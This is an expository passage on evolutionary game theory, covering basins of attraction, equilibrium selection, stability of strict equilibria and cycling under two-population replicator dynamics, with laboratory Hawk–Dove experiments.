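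The risk-dominant equilibrium can have the smaller basin only if one saddle share is above 1/2 and the other is below. For example, row payoffs k · diag(4, 1) and column payoffs B = diag(2, 3) put the saddle at (3/5, 1/5). The first equilibrium is risk dominant for every k, and at k = 1 it has the larger basin. At k = 0.01, where the row population evolves a hundred times more slowly, its basin covers only about 0.43 of the square, and this share tends to 0.4 as k approaches 0.

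Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, compare risk dominance with basin size using the trajectory that starts at the centre of the square, (1/2, 1/2). They call the equilibrium it reaches *centroid dominant* and the one with the largest basin *basin dominant*. They prove that an equilibrium that is both risk dominant and centroid dominant is basin dominant, and that the basin-dominant equilibrium is always risk dominant or centroid dominant. With only two strict equilibria, these statements are equivalent, ties aside. In the last example, the trajectory from the centre reaches the first equilibrium at k = 1 and the second at k = 0.01, so the basin-dominant equilibrium is centroid dominant in both cases but risk dominant only at k = 1.

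Testing the centre only requires comparing H there with its value at the saddle, and testing risk dominance takes two multiplications. If both tests favour the same equilibrium, we can tell from the theorem which basin is larger without integrating anything.

Other methods of selecting an equilibrium also depend on the payoff scales. Hofbauer's lecture slides, *Equilibrium Selection*, consider populations spread along a line whose members interact locally and migrate at random. One equilibrium then usually drives out the other. With equal scales the risk-dominant equilibrium spreads, and if x* and y* are both below 1/2, the first spreads whatever the scales. In a region between these cases, which one spreads depends on the ratio of the scales. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2016) starts with players who choose almost at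 random and follows the equilibrium as their errors vanish. The path need not end at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In one version it ends at the equilibrium where the sum of the square roots of the two players' payoffs is larger. In the last example, this is the first equilibrium at k = 1 and the second at k = 0.01.

### Basins and average performance in potential games

Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, use conserved quantities to study how well populations do on average in potential games. In these games, changes in a single function of the state track every player's gain from switching strategies alone. Examples include coordination games in which both players receive the same payoff, and congestion games, in which a road or server becomes worse to use as more players choose it.

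They first prove that in linear congestion games and in networks of coordination games, every trajectory converges to a single rest point. They then prove that the starting states that lead to unstable rest points have zero volume, so the basins of the stable ones cover the rest of the state space. Finally, they use conserved quantities to locate the boundaries between basins, as described above for two-by-two games.

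Their main example is the Stag Hunt. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 5 each, and two who both hunt hare get 2 each. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 4. If x and y are the shares of the two populations that hunt stag, then a1 = b1 = 1, a2 = b2 = 2, and the saddle is at (2/3, 2/3). The separatrix satisfies x²(1 − x) = y²(1 − y), which factors into the diagonal x = y and the ellipse x² + xy + y² = x + y. The diagonal is the outgoing curve, and an arc of the ellipse is the separatrix. The hare basin has area (9 + 2√3π)/27, or about 0.7364, which leaves about 0.2636 for the stag basin. When one population plays the game against itself, it converges to all hare from every starting share of stag hunters below 2/3, so the hare basin is 2/3 of the segment.

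The equilibrium with payoff 5 therefore has a much smaller basin than the one with payoff 2. A bonus that depends only on the other side's choice does not affect the flow, so Panageas and Piliouras can subtract 4 from what each player gets when the other hunts stag. The result is a pure coordination game with the same trajectories, in which each player gets 1 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. In this version the equilibrium with the higher payoff has the larger basin. Basin size depends on what players lose by deviating, so the equilibrium with the larger basin can have either the higher or the lower payoff.

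In the general version, where the payoffs are 1 at one equilibrium and w at the other, the boundary between the basins has no simple formula, so Panageas and Piliouras enclose it between polygons. For w above 1, their bounds imply that the better equilibrium's basin covers between w/(w + 1) and 1 − 2/(w + 1)² of the square. At w = 2, these bounds are 0.667 and 0.778, and the exact value is 0.7364.

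The *price of anarchy* is the best achievable total payoff divided by the total payoff at the worst equilibrium. In this game it equals w, which has no upper bound. Panageas and Piliouras define an *average price of anarchy*, which replaces the payoff at the worst equilibrium with the average payoff over all equilibria, each weighted by the size of its basin. At w = 2 the average payoff is 0.7364 × 2 + 0.2636 × 1 = 1.7364 per player, compared with a best of 2, so the ratio is 1.15. Across all values of w, the largest ratio lies between 1.15 and 1.21, because few starting states lead to the worst equilibrium when w is large. In congestion games where players with equal loads choose among machines, the average price of anarchy is at most 1.5.

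These figures depend on the game belonging to the right class. In the original Stag Hunt, the same basins give an average payoff of 0.7364 × 2 + 0.2636 × 5 = 2.79. The best payoff is 5, which is 1.79 times the average.

### Partial answers for larger games

With three or more strategies, most games have no conserved quantity that marks the boundary. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) builds a substitute for any bimatrix game with a strict equilibrium. It uses, for each population, the logarithm of the ratio between the share of the equilibrium strategy and that of its most threatening rival. The payoffs give a lower bound on how fast each logarithm rises, and this bound depends only on the other logarithm. Replacing the actual rates with these bounds produces a two-variable system that has a conserved quantity. A formula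 derived from that quantity gives a number E for each starting state, and if E is positive, play converges to the equilibrium.

Hirota's example adds a fourth strategy, "coordinate", to rock-paper-scissors. Two players who both coordinate get 2 each, and both get nothing if only one does. At the start, 10 per cent of the row population and 96 per cent of the column population coordinate. The column share falls because few row members coordinate. E is still positive, because the row share rises quickly and becomes large before the column population has stopped coordinating, as in the race described above.

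The test is one-sided, since a state with a negative E may still lead to the target. In two-strategy coordination games, the right choice of constants makes the certified region equal to the whole basin. In Hirota's experiments on random games, the fraction of the basin the test covers shrank rapidly as the number of strategies grew. But every trajectory that converges to the target eventually enters the certified region, so the test can confirm the outcome during play.

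### Does a larger basin make an equilibrium more likely?

In *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, Zhang (2012) gives the case for choosing the equilibrium with the largest basin, which is that a population with an uncertain initial state is more likely to end there. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), a paper on learning algorithms, likewise treats a basin's relative size as the likelihood that learning converges to its equilibrium. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) applies this interpretation, running the two-population equations from 1,000 random starting states to compare equilibria when players are more or less patient.

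The inference from a basin's size to the likelihood of reaching its equilibrium holds only if every starting state is equally likely, and the replicator equations don't imply that. Suppose that in the Stag Hunt each population starts with a stag share between 50 and 100 per cent, with all values equally likely. Play then reaches the stag equilibrium from 79 per cent of these starting states, compared with 26 per cent when the shares can take any value.

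Even the meaning of "equally likely" depends on how the modeller lists the strategies. Suppose stag hunters in both populations wear either red or blue hats, which don't affect payoffs. The two kinds always earn the same, so their combined share changes exactly as before. But each population now has three strategies, so its state is a point in a triangle, and a point drawn uniformly from that triangle gives the two stag strategies two thirds of the population on average. If starting states are drawn uniformly from the two triangles, 58 per cent lead to the stag equilibrium and 42 per cent to the hare equilibrium, which had the larger basin before the hats were added.

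Panageas and Piliouras describe the uniform distribution of starting states as only a default for an observer who knows nothing about the players. Their method accepts any starting distribution, which the dynamics turn into a distribution over equilibria. The separatrix between basins doesn't depend on the starting distribution, so someone with data on the starting shares can see which basin they fall in without using the basins' areas.

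A second difficulty is that the basins depend on the model. Miękisz and Płatkowski (2018), in *Population dynamics with a stable efficient equilibrium*, study a single population spread over two habitats. Players migrate to wherever their strategy earns more, so those who use the better-paying but riskier strategy gather in one place. If the habitats start out different enough and migration is fast enough, most individuals end up using that strategy, even when both habitats start in the other strategy's basin. The basins also depend on the learning rule. *Basins of Attraction* constructs symmetric three-strategy games in which the basins under replicator dynamics barely overlap with those under best-response learning, where players switch to whatever strategy is currently best.

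Random mistakes give a reason to compare basin sizes without assuming where the populations start. If members occasionally choose the wrong strategy, the populations will eventually leave any equilibrium. Miękisz and Płatkowski explain that leaving a larger basin usually takes more mistakes, so when mistakes are rare, the populations spend most of their time at the equilibrium with the larger basin. However, Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, describe a large basin as necessary but not sufficient for an equilibrium to survive this test of rare mistakes.

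With two populations, the number of mistakes also depends on how many members each has. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) computes how many mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium when players choose best replies apart from rare errors. In the game with the curved separatrix, with N risk-neutral members in each population, leaving the first equilibrium takes 0.5N mistakes in the row population or 0.8N in the column population, so the minimum is 0.5N. Leaving the second takes 0.5N in the row population or 0.2N in the column population, so the minimum is 0.2N. The first equilibrium is harder to leave, which agrees with its basin of 0.76. Rescaling the payoffs does not affect this calculation, but the sizes of the populations and their members' attitudes to risk can change the result.

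Some laboratory evidence supports basin size as a predictor of behavior. In repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, players can always defect or follow "Grim", which cooperates until the other side defects and then defects forever. Dal Bó and Pujals report that in experiments by Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, cooperation was more frequent when Grim had a larger basin against constant defection. The game in those experiments is symmetric, so the relative speed of two populations plays no part.

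## Which equilibria attract nearby populations?

In the two-strategy games without ties, every attractor was a corner of the square and a strict Nash equilibrium. For any number of strategies, a rest point of the two-population replicator equations is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Mixed equilibria therefore never attract all nearby states.

### Stable states are Nash equilibria

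Suppose a rest point is not a Nash equilibrium. Then some absent strategy, say row i, would earn more than the row population's average by some ε > 0. Payoffs vary continuously with the state, so row i earns at least ε/2 more than the average at every state close enough to the rest point. If a few members adopt row i, its share grows exponentially at a rate of at least ε/2 while the state stays close, so the state must eventually leave this neighborhood. The rest point is therefore not Lyapunov stable, and no interior trajectory converges to it.

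Every Lyapunov stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, and so is every state to which an interior trajectory converges. Hofbauer and Sigmund list these facts for a single population as part of what is sometimes called the "folk theorem of evolutionary game theory". The same argument applies to two populations.

The converses are false. The mixed equilibrium of the concert game is unstable, even though the interior trajectories on the separatrix converge to it. The centre of the square in Matching Pennies is Lyapunov stable, but the trajectories around it do not converge to it.

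### Why strict equilibria attract

At a strict equilibrium (i, j), row i is the only best reply to column j, and column j is the only best reply to row i. When nearly everyone uses these strategies, row i earns more than every other row and column j earns more than every other column, so their population shares, x_i and y_j, keep rising. The state therefore stays close to the equilibrium and converges to it.

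As with two strategies, the eigenvalues at a corner (i, j) are the payoff changes for lone deviators, a_kj − a_ij for each alternative row k and b_il − b_ij for each alternative column l. At a strict equilibrium all are negative, and the deviation that lowers payoff least dies out most slowly. At (Bach, Bach), for example, Stravinsky disappears more slowly from the column population than from the row population.

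### Why nothing else attracts

The proof uses the logarithms of ratios of shares. For an interior state, take the last strategy of each population as the reference and define

u_i = log(x_i/x_n) for i = 1, …, n − 1, and v_j = log(y_j/y_m) for j = 1, …, m − 1.

These n + m − 2 numbers determine the state, and each can take any real value. By the ratio form of the equations,

du_i/dt = (Ay)_i − (Ay)_n, dv_j/dt = (x·B)_j − (x·B)_m.

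The right side of the first equation contains y but not x, so it depends only on v. The right side of the second depends only on u. The whole system therefore has the form

du/dt = f(v), dv/dt = g(u).

The *divergence* of a flow measures whether a small cloud of states expands or shrinks as it moves. It is the sum of the derivatives of each coordinate's speed with respect to that same coordinate. Here the speed of each u_i does not depend on u, and the speed of each v_j does not depend on v, so every term is zero. By Liouville's theorem, a cloud of starting states therefore keeps the same volume in these coordinates, though it may stretch, bend and spread out.

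If an interior rest point were asymptotically stable, the flow would eventually squeeze a small ball around it into a ball of half the radius, reducing its volume, which is impossible. The same reasoning rules out attracting loops and any other attractor in the interior. Hofbauer compares the motion to that of a particle in an incompressible fluid.

The flow can preserve volume in log-ratio coordinates and still converge to a corner because the corners lie infinitely far away in those coordinates. Near (Bach, Bach), the area of a cloud of points in the square shrinks roughly like e^(−5t). Converting that area to log-ratio coordinates multiplies it by 1/[x(1 − x)y(1 − y)], which grows like e^(5t), so the two effects cancel.

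The argument so far covers rest points at which every strategy is present. If some strategies are absent, the rest point lies on the face of the state space that contains only the strategies in use. Trajectories that start on this face stay on it and follow the replicator equations of the smaller game obtained by deleting the absent rows and columns. The rest point is interior in that smaller game. If the face has one or more dimensions, the flow on it preserves volume, so the rest point can't attract even the nearby states on that face.

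The only remaining candidates are the corners. An asymptotically stable corner (i, j) is Lyapunov stable, so it must be a Nash equilibrium. If it is not strict because another row k earns as much as row i against column j, then every mixture of rows i and k against column j is also a rest point. Some of these rest points lie arbitrarily close to the corner, so the corner is not asymptotically stable. The same holds for ties between columns. An asymptotically stable rest point must therefore be a strict Nash equilibrium.

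Hofbauer credits Ethan Akin with discovering that the flow preserves volume. For the proof that no interior state attracts nearby populations, Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a 1983 paper by Ilan Eshel and Akin, along with their own books. Hofbauer simplified the proof by using log-ratio coordinates.

His form of the equations also explains why the eigenvalues at the interior rest point of a two-strategy game came in pairs of opposite sign. Near an interior rest point, the linear approximation has the form du/dt = Mv, dv/dt = Nu, where u and v are the two populations' deviations from that point. Reversing the sign of v and running time backwards leaves these equations unchanged, so if λ is an eigenvalue, −λ is too. If any eigenvalue has a negative real part, another has a positive one, and the rest point is unstable. An interior equilibrium can therefore be Lyapunov stable only if all its eigenvalues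 lie on the imaginary axis, as happens in zero-sum games.

### Strictly dominated strategies

The theorem describes what happens close to an equilibrium. For strictly dominated strategies, a conclusion holds from every interior starting state. A row is strictly dominated if some mixture p of the other rows earns more than it does against every column. Let δ be the smallest of these payoff advantages. By the ratio form,

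log x_i − (p_1 log x_1 + … + p_n log x_n)

falls at a rate of at least δ. The sum in brackets is never positive, so log x_i must tend to minus infinity, and the share of the dominated row tends to zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating. If each population starts with half cooperators, fewer than 0.005 per cent remain after 10 units of time.

A strategy dominated by a mixture can spread before it disappears. Suppose row 1 earns 3 against column 1 and 0 against column 2, row 2 earns 0 against column 1 and 3 against column 2, and row 3 earns 1 against both. Neither of the first two rows dominates row 3, but an equal mixture of them does, because it always earns 1.5. If most of the row population uses row 2 while most of the column population uses column 1, row 3 earns more than the average and spreads at first. But the ratio of x_3 to the square root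 of x_1 x_2 always falls exponentially at rate 0.5, so row 3 eventually disappears.

Once a dominated strategy has become rare, other strategies may be dominated in the game that remains, and Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the replicator equations eliminate these too. But a dominated strategy can survive if it sometimes earns as much as the strategy that dominates it. In the Chain Store game, fighting earns less than accommodating if a competitor enters and the same otherwise, yet incumbents who are prepared to fight can persist.

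### Selten's theorem

Reinhard Selten found a static counterpart to the strict-equilibrium theorem before anyone had written the coupled replicator equations in their present form. His paper, *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (working paper 1978, journal publication 1980), covers contests in which the opponents always have different roles, such as owner and intruder, and each animal knows its own. An animal may find itself in either role, so its strategy specifies what to do in each. Selten proved that an evolutionarily stable strategy can't be mixed in either role.

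For a strategy to be evolutionarily stable, a rare mutant must not earn more against residents than residents earn against each other. If the mutant earns the same, it must earn less against other mutants than residents earn against mutants.

Lecture notes by Geritz (2011) contain a short proof that an evolutionarily stable strategy in a game with owner and intruder roles must be a strict Nash equilibrium, and hence pure. Suppose residents play x as owners and y as intruders, and another intruder strategy y″ does equally well against x. A mutant that plays x as owner and y″ as intruder earns as much against residents as they do, so evolutionary stability requires residents to earn more than mutants do against mutants. But mutant owners also play x, so y″ does as well as y against them, and mutants and residents play the same way as owners. The mutant therefore earns as much as a resident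 against mutants too, and the resident strategy is not evolutionarily stable. The same argument applies to owners, so an evolutionarily stable strategy must be the only best reply in each role.

Hofbauer describes the absence of interior attractors as the dynamic equivalent of this result. In a single population, every evolutionarily stable strategy attracts nearby populations, but Hofbauer and Sigmund note that some attracting states are not evolutionarily stable. When members of two populations interact only with the other population, the evolutionarily stable states and the attracting states are both the strict equilibria.

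### Evolutionary stability for two populations

Later authors proposed definitions of evolutionary stability for separate populations that may each contain mutants. Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, compare them. Each requires residents to do better than mutants in some sense:

| Where residents must earn more than mutants | States that qualify in a bimatrix game |
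|---|---|
| In total, summed over the two populations (Taylor and others) | Strict equilibria |
| In both populations | Strict equilibria and some pure equilibria with ties |
| In at least one population (Ross Cressman's *two-species ESS*) | Strict equilibria |

The stability condition reduces to strictness because mutants can appear in only one population. Suppose only the column population contains mutants. The row population then has no mutants to compare with its residents, and the column players face the same opponents as before. The column residents must therefore earn strictly more than every possible mutant against the current row population. Applying the same test to row mutants gives the other half of the definition of a strict equilibrium.

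The definition that requires an advantage in both populations can't include this test, since row residents would have to earn more than themselves. Leaving it out admits states that do not attract. Suppose that row 1 earns 1 more than row 2 against column 2 and the same against column 1, and that column 1 earns 1 more than column 2 against row 2 and the same against row 1. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − y), dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

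The corner (1, 1) meets this definition, but the ratio y/x is constant along every trajectory, so only trajectories with x = y reach the corner. A trajectory that starts at (0.5, 0.4), for example, ends at (1, 0.8).

Some mixed equilibria satisfy Cressman's condition if mutants must appear in both populations at once. Hofbauer and Sigmund use a closely related concept, the *Nash–Pareto pair*. This is a Nash equilibrium from which the two sides can't both gain by deviating together. The centre of Matching Pennies is one, because whatever one side gains the other loses. An interior Nash–Pareto pair is Lyapunov stable but never asymptotically stable.

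Dubey, Chakraborty and Chakraborty (2024), in *Oscillatory equilibrium in asymmetric evolutionary games*, point out that a two-species ESS can be mixed and still attract nearby states when individuals also interact within their own population. The row population's payoffs then depend on x as well as y, so the equations no longer have the form that preserves volume.

### Hawk–Dove with one and two populations

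In the Hawk–Dove contest described earlier, let the territory be worth V = 2. A Dove leaves it to a Hawk, and two Doves share it. Two Hawks are equally likely to win, and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C = 4, so each has an expected payoff of (2 − 4)/2 = −1.

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **Dove** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If a single population contains a share x of Hawks, Hawks earn 2 − 3x and Doves earn 1 − x, so

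dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The population settles at half Hawks from any mixed starting state. Everyone then earns 0.5 on average, half of what an all-Dove population would earn.

With two populations, whose shares of Hawks are x and y, the same payoffs give

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y), dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

The state (1/2, 1/2) is still an equilibrium, but its eigenvalues are now −1/2 and 1/2, so it is a saddle. If the two populations start with equal shares of Hawks, they follow the one-population equation and settle at one half. Otherwise, the population that starts with more Hawks ends up all Hawk and the other ends up all Dove.

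A small difference between the two populations grows slowly at first. If their shares of Hawks start at 51 and 49 per cent, they reach 60 and 40 per cent after 4.6 units of time and 99 and 1 per cent after 11. In the final state Hawks earn 2 and Doves earn 0. A Dove that started fighting would earn −1, so Doves have no reason to switch.

The labels that separate the two sides need not affect the payoffs. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* uses Selten's model for this case and shows that the distributions of play produced by evolutionarily stable strategies are exactly the strict and symmetric *correlated equilibria* of the underlying game. In a correlated equilibrium, each player follows an outside signal, and nobody gains by ignoring it. Here the roles of owner and intruder are the signal.

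The zoologist Alan Grafen objects that if reproduction depends heavily on winning contests, animals will not respect an asymmetry that always puts them in the losing role, because a consistent loser has little to protect by avoiding injury. In the model, this lowers C for the losing population. If C falls below 2, members of that population do better by fighting Hawks than by giving way, and the outcome with one side all Hawk and the other all Dove is no longer an equilibrium. His objection therefore concerns the payoffs and does not affect the theorem.

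### Laboratory tests

The theory predicts that the same people with the same payoffs will behave differently depending on whom they meet. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested this with V = 12, C = 18 and 3 points added to every payoff. Two Hawks got 0 each, two Doves got 9 each, and a Hawk who met a Dove got 15 while the Dove got 3. The mixed equilibrium has two thirds Hawks. With two populations, one side should end up earning 15 and the other 3, so the side earning 3 has a strong motive to resist.

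The experiment had eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Each session had 20 two-minute periods, in which participants could switch strategy at any moment and saw their payoffs change immediately. For ten periods, everyone played against all the others. For the other ten, the session was split into two fixed halves, and participants played only against the opposite half. Half the sessions reversed this order. The instructions described both arrangements, but participants never learned which one applied. The computer assigned everyone a random strategy at the start of each period.

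The table compares the predictions with the estimates for the end of a period. Efficiency is the total payoff as a share of the maximum, and the Gini coefficient measures inequality, with 0 meaning everyone earns the same.

| | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall share of Hawks | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
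| Gap between the halves' shares of Hawks | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Efficiency | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The predicted gap of 21 points in one population is what chance alone would produce between two groups of six. With two populations, the halves moved apart as the theory predicts but had not separated completely after two minutes.

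The random starting strategies also made it possible to test which equilibrium the populations reach. When one half started above two thirds Hawks and the other below, play returned to the previous period's outcome in 17 of 19 cases if the start favoured that outcome, but in only 9 of 20 if it favoured the opposite one. When both halves started on the same side of two thirds, play returned to the previous outcome in 16 of 19 cases, and which half had more Hawks made no detectable difference.

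This is weak evidence for the replicator equations in particular, which predict that the half with more Hawks always ends up all Hawk. When the halves start on opposite sides of two thirds Hawk, any process in which the strategy with the higher payoff spreads leads to the same corner. The experiment supports the predictions that all such processes share, and it shows that earlier periods also influenced participants.

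Earlier experiments had found much less separation. Oprea and colleagues report that Daniel Friedman's 1996 experiments repeated each game only 10 to 16 times. Play in two-population Hawk–Dove came within one player of the predicted pure equilibrium in 14 per cent of cases, and stayed within two players of the mixed one in 81 per cent. They suggest that a limited number of simultaneous rounds is a poor test of long-run predictions.

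### Partly mixed matching

Many real populations lie between a single population and two separate ones. In *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2016) let a fraction κ of each player's payoff come from the other population and the rest from the player's own. A single population is the case κ = 0, and two separate populations are the case κ = 1.

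Suppose both populations are at the mixed equilibrium, and the share of Hawks then rises by a small amount d in the first and falls by d in the second. The share of Hawks among the first population's opponents changes by (1 − κ)d − κd = (1 − 2κ)d. If κ is below 1/2, its members face more Hawks, so Hawk does worse than Dove and the change dies out. If κ is above 1/2, they face fewer Hawks, so Hawk does better than Dove and the change grows. The mixed equilibrium therefore stops attracting nearby populations at κ = 1/2, whatever V and C are.

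With V = 2 and C = 4, the outcome switches directly from half Hawks in both populations to all Hawk in one and all Dove in the other once more than half of the payoff comes from contact between the populations. For other values of V/C, one population uses a single strategy and the other stays mixed while this share is between 1/2 and the larger of V/C and 1 − V/C. With V = 12 and C = 18, this range runs from 1/2 to 2/3. Any contact within a population makes the flow contract volume in the log-ratio coordinates, but the mixed equilibrium attracts only when at least half of the payoff comes from contact within populations.

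Benndorf and colleagues tested these predictions with 144 participants, using the payoffs from the 2011 experiment. Each of the six sessions had two populations of 12 and went through six values of κ in a varying order, for 210 seconds each. The gap between the populations' shares of Hawks, averaged over the last minute, was as follows.

| κ | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
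| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in three sessions, about 0.15 in the others |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95, but 0.45 in one session |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

Separation appeared roughly where the theory places it, but it was weaker than predicted near the threshold, and there were fewer Hawks than predicted at the mixed equilibrium. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game*, show that a model in which players choose good replies with some random noise predicts both deviations.

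Most of the players who departed from the predicted pure outcome were in the Dove population. At κ = 1, a Dove who switches to Hawk loses 3 points, while a Hawk who switches to Dove loses 6. At κ = 0.8, a switching Dove loses only 1.2 points. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that some Doves also deviated deliberately, to push play towards the equilibrium that favoured their own side. The losses from switching are the eigenvalues at the corner with their signs reversed, so the corner attracts more strongly when the losses are larger. In a later experiment with 48 variants of these coupled games, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) found that play settled further from the predicted state when the eigenvalues there were smaller in absolute value.

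## When do the populations cycle or become chaotic instead of settling?

In Matching Pennies, which has no strict equilibrium, the two populations' shares of heads circle the centre of the square forever. In larger games without a strict equilibrium, the populations may move chaotically or swing ever closer to the boundary of the state space. Their behaviour depends largely on whether the game has a conserved quantity like the function H of the two-strategy case.

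### The conserved quantity in larger games

In a zero-sum game B = −A, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Suppose the game has an interior equilibrium (p, q), and let v be the row player's payoff there. Against q every row earns v, so x·Aq = v for every x. Against p every column earns −v, so p·Ay = v for every y. The growth rates of the shares then give

d/dt Σ p_i log x_i = p·Ay − x·Ay = v − x·Ay

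d/dt Σ q_j log y_j = −x·Aq + x·Ay = −v + x·Ay

d/dt (Σ p_i log x_i + Σ q_j log y_j) = 0.

In Matching Pennies the conserved sum is half the logarithm of x(1 − x)y(1 − y), the product found earlier. In general it equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergences of x from p and of y from q, so the total divergence from equilibrium stays constant along each trajectory. The sum has a single peak at (p, q) and falls to minus infinity at the boundary. Trajectories that start near the equilibrium therefore stay near it, and no interior trajectory approaches the boundary.

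The argument also covers rescaled zero-sum games, where B equals −cA for some positive c, apart from constants that do not affect the flow. The right side of the second line is then multiplied by c, and the conserved quantity becomes c Σ p_i log x_i + Σ q_j log y_j. (The formula in Hofbauer's paper has the wrong sign in front of its second sum; the one in Hofbauer and Sigmund is correct.) Dawkins's courtship game is a rescaled zero-sum game with c = 2/3.

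Hofbauer and Sigmund give a test for rescaled zero-sum games. It uses the number a_ij − a_il − a_kj + a_kl, which measures how much the advantage of row i over row k depends on whether the other side plays column j or l. The game is a rescaled zero-sum game if the same combination of B's entries is −c times as large, with the same c > 0 for every choice of rows and columns. With two strategies on each side, there is only one such number per player, so any two numbers of opposite sign pass the test. With three strategies, there are four independent numbers per player, and the ratio of B's number to A's must be the same for all four. A small change to one payoff usually breaks this pattern.

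### Why trajectories return

In a rescaled zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting state infinitely often. This is *Poincaré recurrence*. It occurs because the flow preserves volume in log-ratio coordinates and the conserved quantity confines each trajectory to a bounded region.

In any small ball of starting states, the states that never return to the ball form a set of zero volume. The images of this set after one long time step, two steps, three steps and so on cannot overlap. If the third and tenth images shared a state, running time back three steps would show that a state in the set had returned after seven steps, but no state in the set returns. The images all have the same volume and lie in one bounded region, which can hold infinitely many separate sets of equal volume only if that volume is zero.

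*Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) uses the same two facts to prove recurrence for rescaled zero-sum games on networks, in which each player plays a two-player game with each neighbour. If a zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, some strategies die out. Biggar and Shames (2023), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, cite a proof by Piliouras and Shamma that every interior trajectory then converges to the face of the state space that contains the equilibrium strategies.

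Recurrence does not determine how long a return takes or what happens in between. Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2026), in *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies*, study a single population with four strategies whose game is zero-sum in this sense. If none of the strategies dies out, every interior trajectory is either a rest point or a closed loop. With two populations and three strategies each, the path back can be chaotic, as a later example shows.

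### What time averages can tell us

Although the populations never settle, their average behaviour does. Suppose that along some trajectory every share stays above a fixed positive level. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of x and y from time 0 to time T. Integrating the ratio form of the equations and dividing by T gives

(1/T) [log(x_i/x_k) at time T − log(x_i/x_k) at time 0] = (Aȳ)_i − (Aȳ)_k.

The logarithms on the left stay bounded, so the left side goes to zero at least as fast as 1/T. In the limit, the average column mixture makes all rows equally profitable, and likewise the average row mixture makes all columns equally profitable. Any limit of the averages is therefore an interior Nash equilibrium, and if the game has only one, the averages converge to it. Integrating the growth rate of a single share shows that each population's average payoff also converges to its equilibrium payoff.

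The proof requires only that the trajectory stay away from the boundary. A conserved quantity with a single interior peak guarantees this, even if the game is not zero-sum.

So the equilibrium is a good forecast of long-run frequencies and average payoffs, but it can be a poor forecast of play at any particular moment. At one point on the Matching Pennies loop described earlier, 90 per cent of the row population shows heads, so a column member who shows tails expects to win 0.8, compared with zero at equilibrium. The swings in payoff also matter to anyone who dislikes risk.

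Because averages can hide cycling, *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) examines the order of events in a laboratory experiment. Participants played repeated rounds against random partners, and the population's mixture kept rotating, contrary to the prediction that players simply randomise. The paper explains the rotation with a model of how players respond to their last result.

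However, all of their participants belonged to one population, and the theory differs for two. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* notes that evolutionary cycles in a one-population rock-paper-scissors game may shrink towards the mixed equilibrium or move away from it. With two populations, the flow preserves volume, so the cycles from nearby starting states cannot all shrink. The experiment supports cyclical adjustment in general, but it does not test whether cycles in two populations keep a constant size.

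### Where the conserved quantity comes from

In classical mechanics, a single energy function, the *Hamiltonian*, generates the motion of both positions and momenta. Hofbauer showed that the replicator equations have this form for rescaled zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, with the conserved quantity as the energy. He showed the same for games, such as the concert game, in which B equals cA instead of −cA, again apart from constants that do not affect the flow. He left open whether any other bimatrix games share the property. Alishah and Duarte (2014), in *Hamiltonian Evolutionary Games*, extended the result to several populations that interact in pairs.

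*The Hamiltonian of Poly-matrix Zero-sum Games* (Ota and Fujimoto, 2025) uses different variables, treating the shares as positions and each strategy's accumulated payoff as a momentum. The energy is the sum of all players' payoffs, which is always zero in a zero-sum game, so its conservation gives no new information. The useful information comes from the energy function's symmetries, because by Noether's theorem each continuous symmetry corresponds to a conserved quantity. Adding the same constant to all of one player's accumulated payoffs leaves the energy unchanged, and this symmetry corresponds to conservation of the sum of that player's shares. A second symmetry corresponds to conservation of the total divergence from an interior equilibrium.

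Ota and Fujimoto then modify the equations to break the second conservation law. A strategy's growth now depends on its payoff plus α times the rate at which the original equations would be changing that payoff, where α is positive, so players in effect anticipate the other side's movement. The divergence then falls, and play converges to the equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, the eigenvalues at the centre change from ±i to −α ± i, so the closed loops become inward spirals. Even a small α is enough, so the closed loops are a fragile prediction about real learners.

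### Chaos in Rock–Paper–Scissors

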